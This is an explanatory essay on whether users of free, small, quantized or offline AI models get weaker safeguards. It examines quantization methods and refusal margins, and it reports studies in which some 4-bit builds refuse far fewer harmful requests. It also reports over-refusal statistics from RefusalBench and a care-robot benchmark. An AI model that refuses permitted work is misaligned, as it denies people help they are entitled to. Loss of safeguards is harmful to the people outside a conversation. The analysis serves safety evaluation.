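# Unequal safety for users who can only run compressed or older AI models

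## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Developers of AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, release them in many versions. The largest run on the developer's servers, and heavy use of them usually costs money. Smaller ones are free to use or come as files that anyone can download, and programmers shrink these files further to fit on a laptop or phone. People with little money, cheap devices or free accounts may therefore use a different model than paying customers do. The evidence is scattered and mixed on whether that model is also less safe for them, and whether the difference is unfair.

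Suppose two women are seven months pregnant, and both have a bad headache and swollen hands, which can be signs of dangerously high blood pressure. One asks an assistant she pays for every month. A large model on the provider's servers answers, and separate software checks the exchange. The other has no reliable internet connection, so she asks an app that runs a small model on her cheap phone. The model's internal numbers are each stored in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, and no person or software checks its answer.

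Okenla, John and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-First Quantized AI*, describe a maternal-health assistant that their organisation, HelpMum Africa, built for Nigeria's patchy mobile coverage. It runs a compressed copy of Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google. On a phone with 6 GB of memory, it completed all nine test requests without a network, in a median time of 14.3 seconds. Clinicians rated 150 of the model's answers and accepted 147; one of the other three was flagged for a critical error. On an emulated phone with 4 GB, the operating system shut the model down during startup. Okenla and colleagues did not put the same questions to a large paid assistant, so their results don't show whether a woman using this app gets better or worse advice than a woman using a paid one.

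### The four premises

The charge that poorer users get less safe AI rests on four premises:

1. People with less money disproportionately use compressed, small or older models.
2. Those models have weaker safeguards, a safeguard being anything that keeps an AI system from harming its user or others.
3. Weaker safeguards expose these users to more harm.
4. The inequality is avoidable and unjustified.

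The charge needs all four, and each can fail while the other three hold.

Establishing who uses which model requires a count of users. *Looking beyond the cloud*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, recommends running models on or near the user's device in low- and middle-income countries, where connections, power supply and cost limit the use of distant servers. That recommendation is not a count of users. Ferrara's *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026) states that almost every language model with a broad audience runs in compressed form, on servers as well as on phones. If Ferrara is right, many paying customers use compressed models too. The owners of the cheapest phones may have no model on the device at all, as the failed start on 4 GB suggests.

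Whether the safeguards are weaker depends on the model, the compression method and the language. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reports that compression generally lowered safety scores, most clearly in languages other than English and especially in Korean, but raised them under some conditions. A lower score in Korean is weak evidence about how safe a compressed model is for someone using it in English.

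Even a real loss of safety may not harm a particular user, because it may affect only requests she never makes, or she may check the model's answers with a nurse. If she is harmed more, that is not necessarily unjust when no better model would fit on her phone and nobody could pay to run one for her. The complaint is much stronger if developers leave out a cheap fix, though how strong depends on one's theory of fairness.

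### Weights, builds and compression

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on enormous amounts of text. The smaller of the two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has about 21 billion weights. A model's weights hold both its medical knowledge and its tendency to refuse to explain how to build a bomb, so a programmer has no separate safety file to leave untouched while shrinking the rest.

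An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that a provider can repair a hosted model for everybody at once, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot make people replace the copies they already have. They also argue that open weights let communities with few resources adapt models to their own languages and keep private data on their own machines. The woman with the offline app benefits from this openness, but her copy misses the repairs that a hosted model would receive.

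Developers usually store each of a model's weights with 16 bits, and this version is the full-precision original. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, often 8 or 4, by rounding it to a smaller set of values. This shrinks the file and slightly changes every weight. According to Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models*, a text-only Gemma 4 E2B can run in less than 1 GB of memory. HelpMum's app, which includes the same model, peaked at 1.5 to 1.8 GB on its test phone. In its developer documentation, Google describes the trade-off as one between capability and the use of memory, power and processing, and adds that a less capable version may be enough for the task. A build is a compressed copy made with a given method at a given number of bits. One model can have many builds, and a test of one does not show how another behaves.

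Pruning removes weights or whole parts of a model. *UCR researchers fortify AI against rogue rewiring* (Bernstein, 2025), a news item from the University of California, Riverside, explains that when engineers trim a model to save power on a phone or in a car, they can remove the parts that keep it from giving criminals instructions. The Riverside researchers developed a method for preserving safeguards in models that others have stripped down, which is relevant to whether such losses can be avoided.

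In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model, with its own weights, to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", rather than rounding or cutting the teacher's weights. What the student learns depends on which outputs the developer chooses. A student trained only on the teacher's mathematical outputs gets no examples of how to answer someone who is suicidal.

### Compressed, small, old and free

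People discussing cheap AI often conflate four properties, none of which implies any other. A model is compressed if someone has shrunk it from a larger original. It is small by design if its developer gave it few weights from the start. It is old if newer versions have replaced it, and free if the user pays nothing.

Users of a compressed model may blame the compression for poor answers that have another cause. Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, trained a small model, Gemma 2B, to give first-aid advice on a phone without a network. Four large models then scored its answers to 41 emergency questions on a scale from 0 to 5. The 4-bit version averaged 2.34 and the 8-bit version 2.32, so doubling the bits did not improve the score. The best of the seven configurations reached only 2.51. Salvi and colleagues suspect gaps in the training data, and the model's size is another possible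 cause. They tested no 16-bit version, so a loss between 16 and 8 bits remains possible. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, also identifies the small model as the bottleneck, rather than the search that supplies it with text from medical documents.

For a fixed amount of memory, a larger, more heavily compressed model can be more accurate than a smaller, less compressed one. *MedPsy* (2026) compares two medical models, one with 4 billion weights and one with 1.7 billion. At about 3 bits per weight, the larger model took up 2.0 GB and outscored the smaller one at 8 bits, which took up 2.1 GB. Below 4 bits, however, the smaller model lost accuracy roughly twice as fast as the larger one, and its developers advise against using any build below 4 bits for medical purposes. These scores measure only accuracy, so they don't show how compression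 affects refusals.

Some models use a low number of bits because their developer built them that way, not because somebody altered them afterward. OpenAI stored most of the weights of its gpt-oss models at 4.25 bits per weight and did the later stages of training in that format, so the ordinary download is already a low-bit model.

A model's age is separate from its size and precision. An old model can be large and run at 16 bits, and any weakness its age causes comes from lacking what developers have learned since. Finally, "free" refers only to price and covers two very different products. A free account with a hosted assistant may include filters and age checks that the provider runs for all its customers, while a downloaded open-weight model comes with none of these.

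One cheap phone can combine all four properties by running a free app with a small model from two years ago, stored at 4 bits. A comparison between that app and a paid assistant might show a large gap in safety without showing which property caused it. The remedies also differ, since better compression will not fix a model that was too small for the job, and a newer model helps only if it fits on the phone.

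### Safeguards in the model and around it

A model-level safeguard is safe behaviour trained into the model's weights, such as refusing a dangerous request or answering a person in crisis with care. A system-level safeguard is protection that the provider runs around the model, such as an age check, the closing of an abusive account, or a classifier (a second program that sorts text into safe and unsafe) that blocks an answer. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction, between safeguards "baked into" the model and external ones that monitor and control it in use. OpenAI warns in its gpt-oss model card that those who deploy the models may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted products.

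Compression and offline use therefore affect different safeguards. Quantizing a model can damage its model-level safeguards but leaves any filter around it in place. Moving a model from a server to a phone removes the provider's system-level safeguards, even if its weights stay at 16-bit precision. A person who runs the full-precision original on an expensive workstation also lacks those system-level safeguards.

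App builders can add some safeguards of their own, within limits. HelpMum's team gave its assistant a local library of 21,673 clinically reviewed question-and-answer passages, though none of the nine requests on the test phone drew on it. Salvi and colleagues added a safety gate, in which the same small model labelled each of its answers safe or unsafe, and a fixed message replaced the unsafe ones. The average score barely changed, from 2.34 to 2.32. The number of answers that all four judges flagged as dangerous fell from four to two, but the number that at least one judge flagged stayed at nine.

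The most common measure of a model-level safeguard is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Researchers often also measure it under jailbreaks, prompts written to get help that the model was trained to refuse. A model that refused every request would have a perfect refusal rate, so a high rate can hide over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) put biology questions to leading models and recorded outright refusals in 20% of the trials that used deliberately legitimate research requests. Three of the models refused more than half of those requests.

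Studies disagree on whether models that refuse more harmful prompts also refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a strong link, with a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on instructions for a care robot and found no significant correlation between obeying harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. The worst over-refuser in that test was a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, which refused 57% of the harmless instructions, so a weak model can be too cautious as well as not cautious enough. The two studies used different prompts and different models, so neither result refutes the other. Both are reason to distrust a refusal rate for one kind of prompt when the rate for the other kind is missing.

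More safeguards do not always help the people they are meant to protect, and needless caution does the most harm to those with nowhere else to turn. Salvi and colleagues therefore gave at most 2 points out of 5 to an answer that only told the user to call emergency services, because in the situations they had in mind there may be no signal and no ambulance. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compared models before and after reversing their safety training, and found that the training had reduced usefulness more for users of other languages than for English speakers.

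### Protecting the user and protecting others

Some safeguards protect the user, such as a careful response to someone who mentions suicide, limits on what a child may see, accurate medical answers, and answers free of stereotypes. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, call part of this "user welfare safety", meaning how safe a model's advice is for an individual who acts on it, given that person's circumstances and vulnerabilities. Other safeguards, such as refusing to help with a computer attack, protect people outside the conversation. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) is largely about harm to these people. It warns that small models, which run on far less computing power, have become more dangerous because compression and related techniques have given them abilities that once required the largest models.

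Suppose a full-precision model refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with writing malicious software, and a 4-bit build of it refuses 85. The additional harm falls on the software's victims, who may own any phone and pay for any assistant. The pregnant woman with the offline app never asks for malicious software. The 4-bit build may answer her questions as well as the original did, or better if it no longer refuses some harmless questions about medicines. A lower refusal rate on attack requests is therefore not, by itself, evidence that people who use compressed models are less safe than other people.

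A version that no longer refuses attacks may also handle a crisis less carefully, because training put both behaviors into the same weights. That link has to be tested, and Ferrara's results are a reason not to assume it. The compressed models in that study still refused harmful requests, but an automatic judge found stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open questions. It is less certain whether compression raised that share, though a refusal test would have missed the stereotypes either way.

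Some refusals protect the person asking, such as a refusal to tell someone how to end his life. A benchmark that mixes such requests with questions about bombs, where refusing protects other people, combines both kinds of protection in one score. Only the self-harm part is relevant to whether poorer users are less safe.

### From failure rates to harm

If a safeguard that does protect the user is weaker in the cheaper model, how much more harm follows depends on how often she relies on it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a paid model fails on 2% of serious health questions and its user asks 10 of them a year. She can expect 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 failures a year, or one every five years. The model on the phone fails on 3%, and its user, who has no clinic nearby, asks 30 a year, so she can expect 30 × 0.03 = 0.9 failures a year. The phone model's failure rate is 1.5 times as high, and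 its user can expect 4.5 times as many failures. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad answer in a year is about 18% for the paid model's user and 60% for the phone model's user.

Most of that gap comes from the number of questions. The better model would reduce the second woman's expected failures from 0.9 to 0.6, while access to a clinic would reduce them to 0.3, because she would ask only 10 questions. A study that reports only failure rates would understate the inequality in this example, and a campaign that addressed only the model would not remove most of it.

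The count also leaves out the adequate answers. The woman with 30 questions gets about 29 of them a year, perhaps many to questions she could have asked no one else. She is worse off than the woman with the paid assistant but may be much better off than she would be with no app, so any claim that weaker safeguards expose her to more harm needs a stated baseline.

American surveys give some support to the idea that people with less access to care rely on AI more. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), a poll by a health-policy organisation, one in five of those who used AI for health named cost or access to care as a major reason, and the share was larger among young and lower-income people. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* reports from the same poll that 40% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their health,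 compared with 31% of insured adults. These figures cover whether people asked at all, so they do not show that anyone asks three times as often. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports more than 580,000 health messages a week to ChatGPT from parts of the United States more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. Without the number of users in those places, that total does not show whether people there ask more often either.

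The same failure can hurt one person more than another. Kempermann and colleagues asked professionals in health care and finance to describe imaginary clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, then used an AI judge to rate the safety of advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The advice scored about 5 out of 7 when the judge had no information about the user, but identical advice scored about 3 when the judge was given details showing that the user was highly vulnerable, for instance through low income, isolation or chronic illness. They did not validate the judge against human experts on any scale, so the existence of the drop is more trustworthy than its size. All three were leading hosted models at the time, so even with a leading model, a vulnerable user can be less safe than a secure one who gets the same answer.

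## Which users get compressed, small or old models

Premise 1 can be expressed as the shares of richer and poorer users who get each kind of model. Only some of the data needed to calculate those shares is public. OpenAI announces which model each type of ChatGPT account gets, and Microsoft estimates how many people in each country use AI at all. How accounts and devices divide by income must mostly be inferred from prices, memory sizes and internet access. That inference is fairly reliable for free accounts, less reliable for models on phones, and weakest for the claim that poorer countries depend on small open-weight models.

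### Free and low-cost accounts

More than 1.2 billion people a week were using ChatGPT by October 2026, according to an OpenAI figure in 凤凰网's *GPT-6向免费用户开放，ChatGPT新增交互界面* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch of GPT-6. The model they get depends on their plan. OpenAI offers individuals a Free plan and three paid ones, Go (the cheapest), Plus and Pro. Employers and schools buy separate plans.

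When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it kept the flagship version, Sol, for Plus, Pro and business customers. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) reported that people on Free and the $8 Go plan could use a middle version, Terra, but only in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in Work, ChatGPT's section for professional tasks. In ordinary chats they stayed on an older model for some weeks. On 6 August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that Free and Go users would move that week to Luna, the version designed for speed, and would soon have unlimited text chats. In October, Free and Go users got GPT-6 Luna one day after customers on Plus and above got GPT-6 Sol.

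The newest release does not seem to have changed this. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu customers as getting the two models in Work and Codex on 17 November. It does not list Free or Go customers, or ordinary chats, where the October split between Luna and Sol apparently still holds.

Free users of ChatGPT therefore no longer wait long for a new generation, but they get a different version of it. Whether that version is small or compressed can only be guessed, because OpenAI's August announcement doesn't include the number of weights or bits per weight for either model. Faster models usually have fewer weights or fewer bits per weight, but Sol may be compressed too, if Ferrara is right that nearly every widely used model is.

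The gap in quality may also be narrow. In OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. On this test, the change of generation mattered far more than the plan. Safety scores need not follow the same pattern.

Free and Go users also get less computing time for a hard question unless they ask for more. Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs* reported that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically passing their harder questions to a slower reasoning model, though they could still select it by hand. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a Think button for the same purpose. People are less likely to use an option they have to find than one that is on by default. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026)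 reports that even in ChatGPT Enterprise, where employers pay, 14% of monthly active users had never used reasoning. A pregnant woman who uses a free account to ask about her headache and swollen hands will probably not look for a button first.

OpenAI's split is no evidence about Google, Anthropic or Meta, which each decide separately what their free users get.

### Who pays for the better version

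In ChatGPT, the divide in model access is between Go and Plus, not between free and paid accounts, so subscription counts are misleading. OpenAI first sold Go in India, its second-largest market, in August 2025. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI to offer ChatGPT Go for free in India for a year* reports OpenAI's statement that the plan helped double its paying subscribers there. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported that Indian users who signed up from 4 November 2025 would get a free year of Go. By January 2026 the plan had reached 170 more countries, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) announced its extension to everywhere ChatGPT operates.

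A count of subscribers would include everyone who pays for Go, even though Go has had the same default model as the Free plan since August 2026. An Indian user whose free year of Go has run out can return to the Free plan and keep the same default model.

Plus costs $20 a month, or $240 a year. Someone who earns $60,000 a year would spend 0.4% of her income on it, and someone who earns $2,000 would spend 12%. OpenAI acknowledges that the price is a larger share of income in poorer markets, and warns that Plus subscribers there may be unusually heavy users for that reason. This fits its finding that, among Plus subscribers, those in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam made the most use of reasoning on average, ahead of those in many richer countries. The comparison covers only subscribers, so it doesn't show how many people in poorer countries pay for the better model.

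OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers a broader group. Since July 2023, weekly users have multiplied fastest in Africa and Asia, and in countries that rank low on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, schooling and life expectancy. But that growth may have started from a very low base, and the analysis pools Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts. OpenAI has the records to make a table of plans by country income, which would settle much of premise 1.

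A person's plan depends on more than their income. OpenAI reports that it has put ChatGPT Edu into every secondary school in Estonia, and the first partners in its education programme also include Jordan and Kazakhstan. Edu was on the November list for GPT-6.2, so a teenager with no money in Tallinn may have access to a newer model than a paying Go subscriber in Delhi. Many people who could afford Plus presumably never buy it, because the free model does what they want.

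Free and Go users are probably poorer, on average, than Plus subscribers. How much poorer is unknown, and the gap could differ a lot between countries.

### Models on the user's own device

On a phone or laptop the main limit is memory. Since 8 bits make a byte, a model's size follows from a short formula:

size in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 3 billion weights takes 3 × 16 ÷ 8 = 6 GB at 16 bits per weight, and 3 × 4.5 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.7 GB at 4.5 bits. One common format averages 4.5 bits because it stores each weight in 4 bits and adds, for every block of 32 weights, a 16-bit number that scales the rounded values back to their original range. Each block therefore takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

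| Weights in the model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 GB | 1 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.7 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 39 GB |

A device needs more memory than this because it also has to hold the conversation so far, the operating system and other apps. HelpMum's app used less than 2 GB at its peak, yet its model failed to start with 4 GB of memory.

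So almost anyone who runs a language model on a phone, rich or poor, runs a compressed one. Richer users can buy phones with enough memory to fit larger compressed models. An 8-billion-weight model at 4.5 bits per weight would leave only 1.5 GB for everything else on HelpMum's test phone, but it could run on an expensive phone with 12 or 16 GB of memory.

The smallest models may be of very little use. Cersosimo (2026), in *Democratizing AI with Small Language Models*, tested nine open-weight models with between 135 million and 3 billion weights on 1,085 multiple-choice questions, covering tasks such as extracting email addresses and applying a rule. The best model, Qwen Coder 3B, got 76% right. The smallest got 30%, and one with 360 million weights got 32%. Random guessing would score about 33%, because the questions had a mix of two, three and four options.

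Size did not fully explain the scores. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 67%, while the slightly larger SmolLM2 1.7B scored only 43%. At 4.5 bits per weight, either would take up less than 1 GB, so two people with identical phones could have very different models, depending on which one the app's developer picked. The test was narrow and counted an answer as wrong unless it was in the required form. Inexpensive extra training also raised the 360-million-weight model's score by 10 points on a smaller set of questions.

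Whether poorer people disproportionately use small offline models depends on how many own a phone that can run one. Where most cheap phones have 4 GB of memory or less, these models are mainly for middle-income people with a decent phone and a bad connection.

Some people who run compressed models on computers are clearly not poor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) mentions Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run quantized models on consumer hardware. A 70-billion-weight model compressed to 4.5 bits per weight still takes 39 GB, far more memory than an ordinary laptop has, so running it requires an expensive computer. Someone who owns one could probably pay for a subscription, but may prefer to keep her data at home or enjoy tinkering.

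Counts of models or downloads don't show which users are students with old laptops. Gomes reports that Hugging Face, a large site for sharing open models, hosted more than two million public models by 2025, but that figure measures supply. Downloads are a closer measure of use, but one enthusiast may download twenty builds in a weekend, while a single file inside a popular app can reach ten thousand phones.

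Someone with a cheap phone and a working connection can use GPT-6 Luna through ChatGPT without a local model. It runs on OpenAI's servers, so it doesn't have to fit in the phone's memory. Local models matter most to people whose connection is unreliable or who cannot afford the data.

### People who use no AI

Many people in poorer countries have no internet access. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts access at 90.1% in the Global North and 65.7% in the Global South, which broadly means the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the North and 15.4% in the South used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's next update, gives 28.8% and 16.2% for the second quarter. The gap in use has widened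 from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6.

Much of that gap may exist because fewer people in the South are online. Dividing the first-quarter figures by the share of people online gives AI use of about 31% among internet users in the North and 23% in the South, which reduces the North's lead from 1.8 times to 1.3 times. This calculation is rough because the internet figures cover all ages and date from 2024, and because Microsoft already uses internet access as an input to its estimates of AI use.

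Adoption is even lower in much of Africa. iAfrica reports that Microsoft's first-quarter estimates were 10.1% for Nigeria, 8.7% for Kenya, and below 8% for Uganda, Tanzania and Ethiopia. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that adoption was probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The poorest people in these countries who don't use the best model usually use no model at all.

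Low adoption also makes it harder to draw conclusions about individuals from data about countries. Where fewer than one adult in twelve uses AI, those who do are likely to be richer, better educated and better connected than their neighbours. A Ugandan who uses ChatGPT every day may well belong to the richest tenth of her country, so data on what Ugandan users get are weak evidence of what poor Ugandans get.

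Offline users are central to the claim of unequal safety, but they are also the hardest to count. Microsoft starts with usage data that its products send back, then adjusts for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. A health app that runs offline on an Android phone may not appear in this data.

### Services built on open-weight models

People may also use a small model because a clinic, ministry or start-up chose it for them. Gomes argues that organisations in most countries have to choose between running limited models on conventional servers and sending their data to a foreign provider. This argument is based partly on a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found that 39 countries host public cloud regions, where companies can rent computing power. Of these countries, 30 offer GPUs, the chips that run large models quickly. China and the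 United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, and the rest of the world had 52.

Only the first of Gomes's two options supports premise 1. Under the second, a clinic in Kampala that sends its questions to a provider's servers can use as large a model as a clinic in London. Gomes quotes an estimate from Stanford's AI Index that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The main objection Gomes raises to this option is dependence on foreign companies, which would handle a country's data. That objection is serious, but it doesn't concern the quality of the model.

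Even so, development bodies are promoting smaller models. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* advises developing economies to adapt affordable, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs. GSMA's recommendation is similar. If governments take this advice, premise 1 will become truer.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers open-weight models that are free to download and a chatbot that requires no subscription. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* cites Microsoft estimates of its market share at the end of 2025: 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and roughly 43% in Russia. Cloud Wars, citing the same Microsoft report, puts the share between 11% and 20% across large parts of Africa.

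These shares support premise 1 less than they appear to. The highest shares reflect politics at least as much as income, because OpenAI has not offered ChatGPT in China, Russia, Belarus or Cuba. The African shares are of a small number of AI users. If DeepSeek had 20% of the market in a country where 8% of working-age people use AI, its users would be 1.6% of the working-age population (0.08 × 0.20).

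DeepSeek's models are not necessarily small, either. The company's own chatbot runs on a hosted model, and Gomes describes its R1 model as one that was claimed to rival the leading proprietary systems when it came out in January 2025. A Kenyan student who picks DeepSeek because it is free may therefore be using a very large model on a remote server. If a developer in Nairobi downloads a small open-weight model for a farming app, the app's users rely on that small model. Market share figures do not distinguish between these two cases.

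Companies with rich customers have the same reason to economise. According to Rojas, OpenAI charges software developers $8 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they send to GPT-6.2 Astra and $40 for every million it produces. For GPT-6.2 Sol it charges $2 and $10. A bank that chooses Sol over Astra for its customer-service chat pays three-quarters less for the same amount of text, wherever its customers live. Someone who pays for the best assistant at home may still get the cheaper model from her bank, without choosing it or knowing about it.

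## How rounding a model's weights changes what it refuses

In English-language tests, some 4-bit builds refuse far fewer harmful requests than the full-precision original, many refuse about as many, and a few refuse more. Because quantization doesn't reliably weaken safeguards, premise 2 is harder to establish for people who run models on their own phones and laptops.

### Rounding four weights

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so a program that quantizes a model has to move every weight to one of a few levels. The simplest method takes a small block of weights, finds the largest (ignoring minus signs), and chooses a scale *s* that puts this weight at 7:

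s = max|w| ÷ 7

Each weight *w* becomes an integer, q = round(w ÷ s). The program stores *q* in 4 bits, plus one copy of *s* for the whole block. When the model runs, the software multiplies *q* by *s* to get the restored weight.

For a block with the weights 0.31, −0.12, 0.07 and 0.50, the scale is 0.50 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.071.

| Original weight | w ÷ s | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
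| 0.31 | 4.34 | 4 | 0.286 | −0.024 |
| −0.12 | −1.68 | −2 | −0.143 | −0.023 |
| 0.07 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.071 | +0.001 |
| 0.50 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.500 | 0 |

The largest weight comes back exactly, and 0.07 barely changes because it happens to lie close to a level. The second weight is off by 19%. At 8 bits the program divides by 127 instead of 7, so the levels are about 18 times closer together and the error on 0.31 shrinks from 0.024 to 0.001.

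Because the weights in a block share one scale, a single large weight makes the rounding coarser for the others. If the last weight were 2.00 instead of 0.50, the scale would be 0.286, and both −0.12 and 0.07 would round to zero. Smaller blocks reduce this problem but require more scales. Some formats also store an offset for each block, so that the 16 levels run from the block's smallest weight to its largest.

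### GPTQ, AWQ and llama.cpp

Plain rounding handles each weight separately, but a layer multiplies many weights by incoming numbers and adds the results. An error in one weight can therefore offset an error in another, and an error matters more when the incoming number is large. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, exploit this by first running sample text through the model.

GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the error so far. In the example, rounding 0.31 to 0.286 loses 0.024. If the first two weights usually receive the same input, GPTQ can add 0.024 to the second, changing it from −0.12 to −0.096. The second weight then rounds to −1 instead of −2, and −1 restores to −0.071. The two original weights sum to 0.19. After plain rounding they sum to 0.143, and after GPTQ they sum to 0.214, which is closer even though the second weight is further from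 its original value.

AWQ looks for the weights that receive large inputs and scales them up before rounding (tianpan.co, *The Quantization Quality Cliff*, 2026). The model scales the inputs down to compensate. For example, doubling a weight of −0.12 to −0.24 gives a stored integer of −3, which represents −0.107 after halving. This reduces the rounding error from 0.023 to 0.013.

llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, has its own formats, with names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K. The digit is roughly the number of bits. Q4_K_M gives each block of 32 weights a scale and an offset, and it keeps some parts of the model at about 6 bits, so its average is closer to 5 bits than to 4.

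GPTQ, AWQ and Q4_K_M builds of the same model have different errors in their weights. The standard versions of these methods are designed to keep the weights or the layers' outputs close to the original, but they do not check whether the finished build refuses the same requests.

### Why a small error can reverse a refusal

A model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software picks the highest-scoring token or draws one at random, favouring high scores. Refusals tend to start with a stock phrase such as "I can't", and the rest of the reply follows from it. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou trace refusal to a small set of internal signals concentrated in the earliest tokens of a reply.

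Suppose the first word of a refusal scores 8.3 and "Sure" scores 8.1. A rounding error that shifts each score by a few tenths can put "Sure" ahead, and the model may then give the harmful answer. If the scores were 12 and 5, the refusal would still be ahead after the same error. The gap between the scores is called the margin.

Experiments on models that make a single choice instead of writing a reply support this account. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found that 90% of the decisions that changed in one model's Q4_K_M build came from the 16% of questions on which the original had been less than 70% confident. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) tested models that score other models' answers and found that, in every setting, at least 89% of the changed decisions had small margins compared with the rounding noise.

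The effect of quantization on margins is less clear. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama studied 16 language models in 2026 and, according to the summary in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), proposed that quantization usually shrinks margins by a roughly constant factor. *Sirius-Tiamat* found little such shrinkage at 4 bits in its own, much smaller kind of decision model. Instead, the margins scattered, and 5.4% of decisions changed at 4 bits, compared with 0.5% at 8 bits and 15.3% at 3 bits.

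If the same holds for refusals, rounding should first change the ones that were only slightly more likely than compliance. But it can also turn compliance into refusal where the margin was small. Small margins therefore explain why individual answers change, but they don't imply that a build becomes more compliant overall.

### Fewer refusals with no loss of quality

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether developers can check that a compressed model still writes well and assume that its safeguards have survived too, a shortcut they may be tempted to take. The paper covered 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with at most about 7 billion weights. The formats were a seven-step range for llama.cpp, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ builds. The study tested each combination on 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts, and all the safety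 prompts were in English.

In nine combinations, quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. These nine included seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, plus two llama.cpp builds at about 2 and 3 bits. Refusal fell by 68 points in the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, 55 in the GPTQ build of Phi-2, and 12 and 16 in the two Mistral-7B builds.

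Refusal rates for the Q4_K_M builds changed by less than 3 percentage points in all six models, according to an AI judge. By the same judge's labels, the largest change was 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after the full set of safety checks, and advises against approving the format without testing.

Programs for home computers, such as Ollama, mostly use llama.cpp's formats, while AWQ and GPTQ builds usually run on graphics cards, often in servers. If Kadadekar's pattern holds more widely, a student with an old laptop may have one of the less affected builds, while a company that runs a compressed model to save money on its server may have one of the most affected.

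Rounding alone may not have caused the largest losses. Llama-3.2-1B's main quality score rose by 8 points in both the AWQ and GPTQ builds, which is odd for a model that has only lost precision. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp, AWQ and GPTQ builds in three different programs, and differences in how these presented the prompts could have changed both quality and refusals. There is stronger evidence that the replies changed. A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 of them and agreed with the first on 90%, and all nine combinations stayed in the dangerous group under its labels. No human checked the labels.

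### What capability scores miss

Kadadekar also compared the quality measures with the safety measures in 36 pairings. In every pairing, the two measures moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others, so a developer could not have used any of these quality scores in place of a safety test.

One reason is that an average can stay the same while the individual decisions change. Suppose a model and its 4-bit build each get 80 of 100 questions right. If they fail on entirely different questions, 40 answers have switched between right and wrong even though the scores match. Rababah, Akcora and Leung (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, propose measuring how far the two sets of correct answers overlap, because accuracy and perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) don't detect such changes. *The Vulnerability Window* reports a small example in which a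 4-bit scoring model with 3 billion weights changed 2.68% of its decisions, while its accuracy fell by only 0.34 points.

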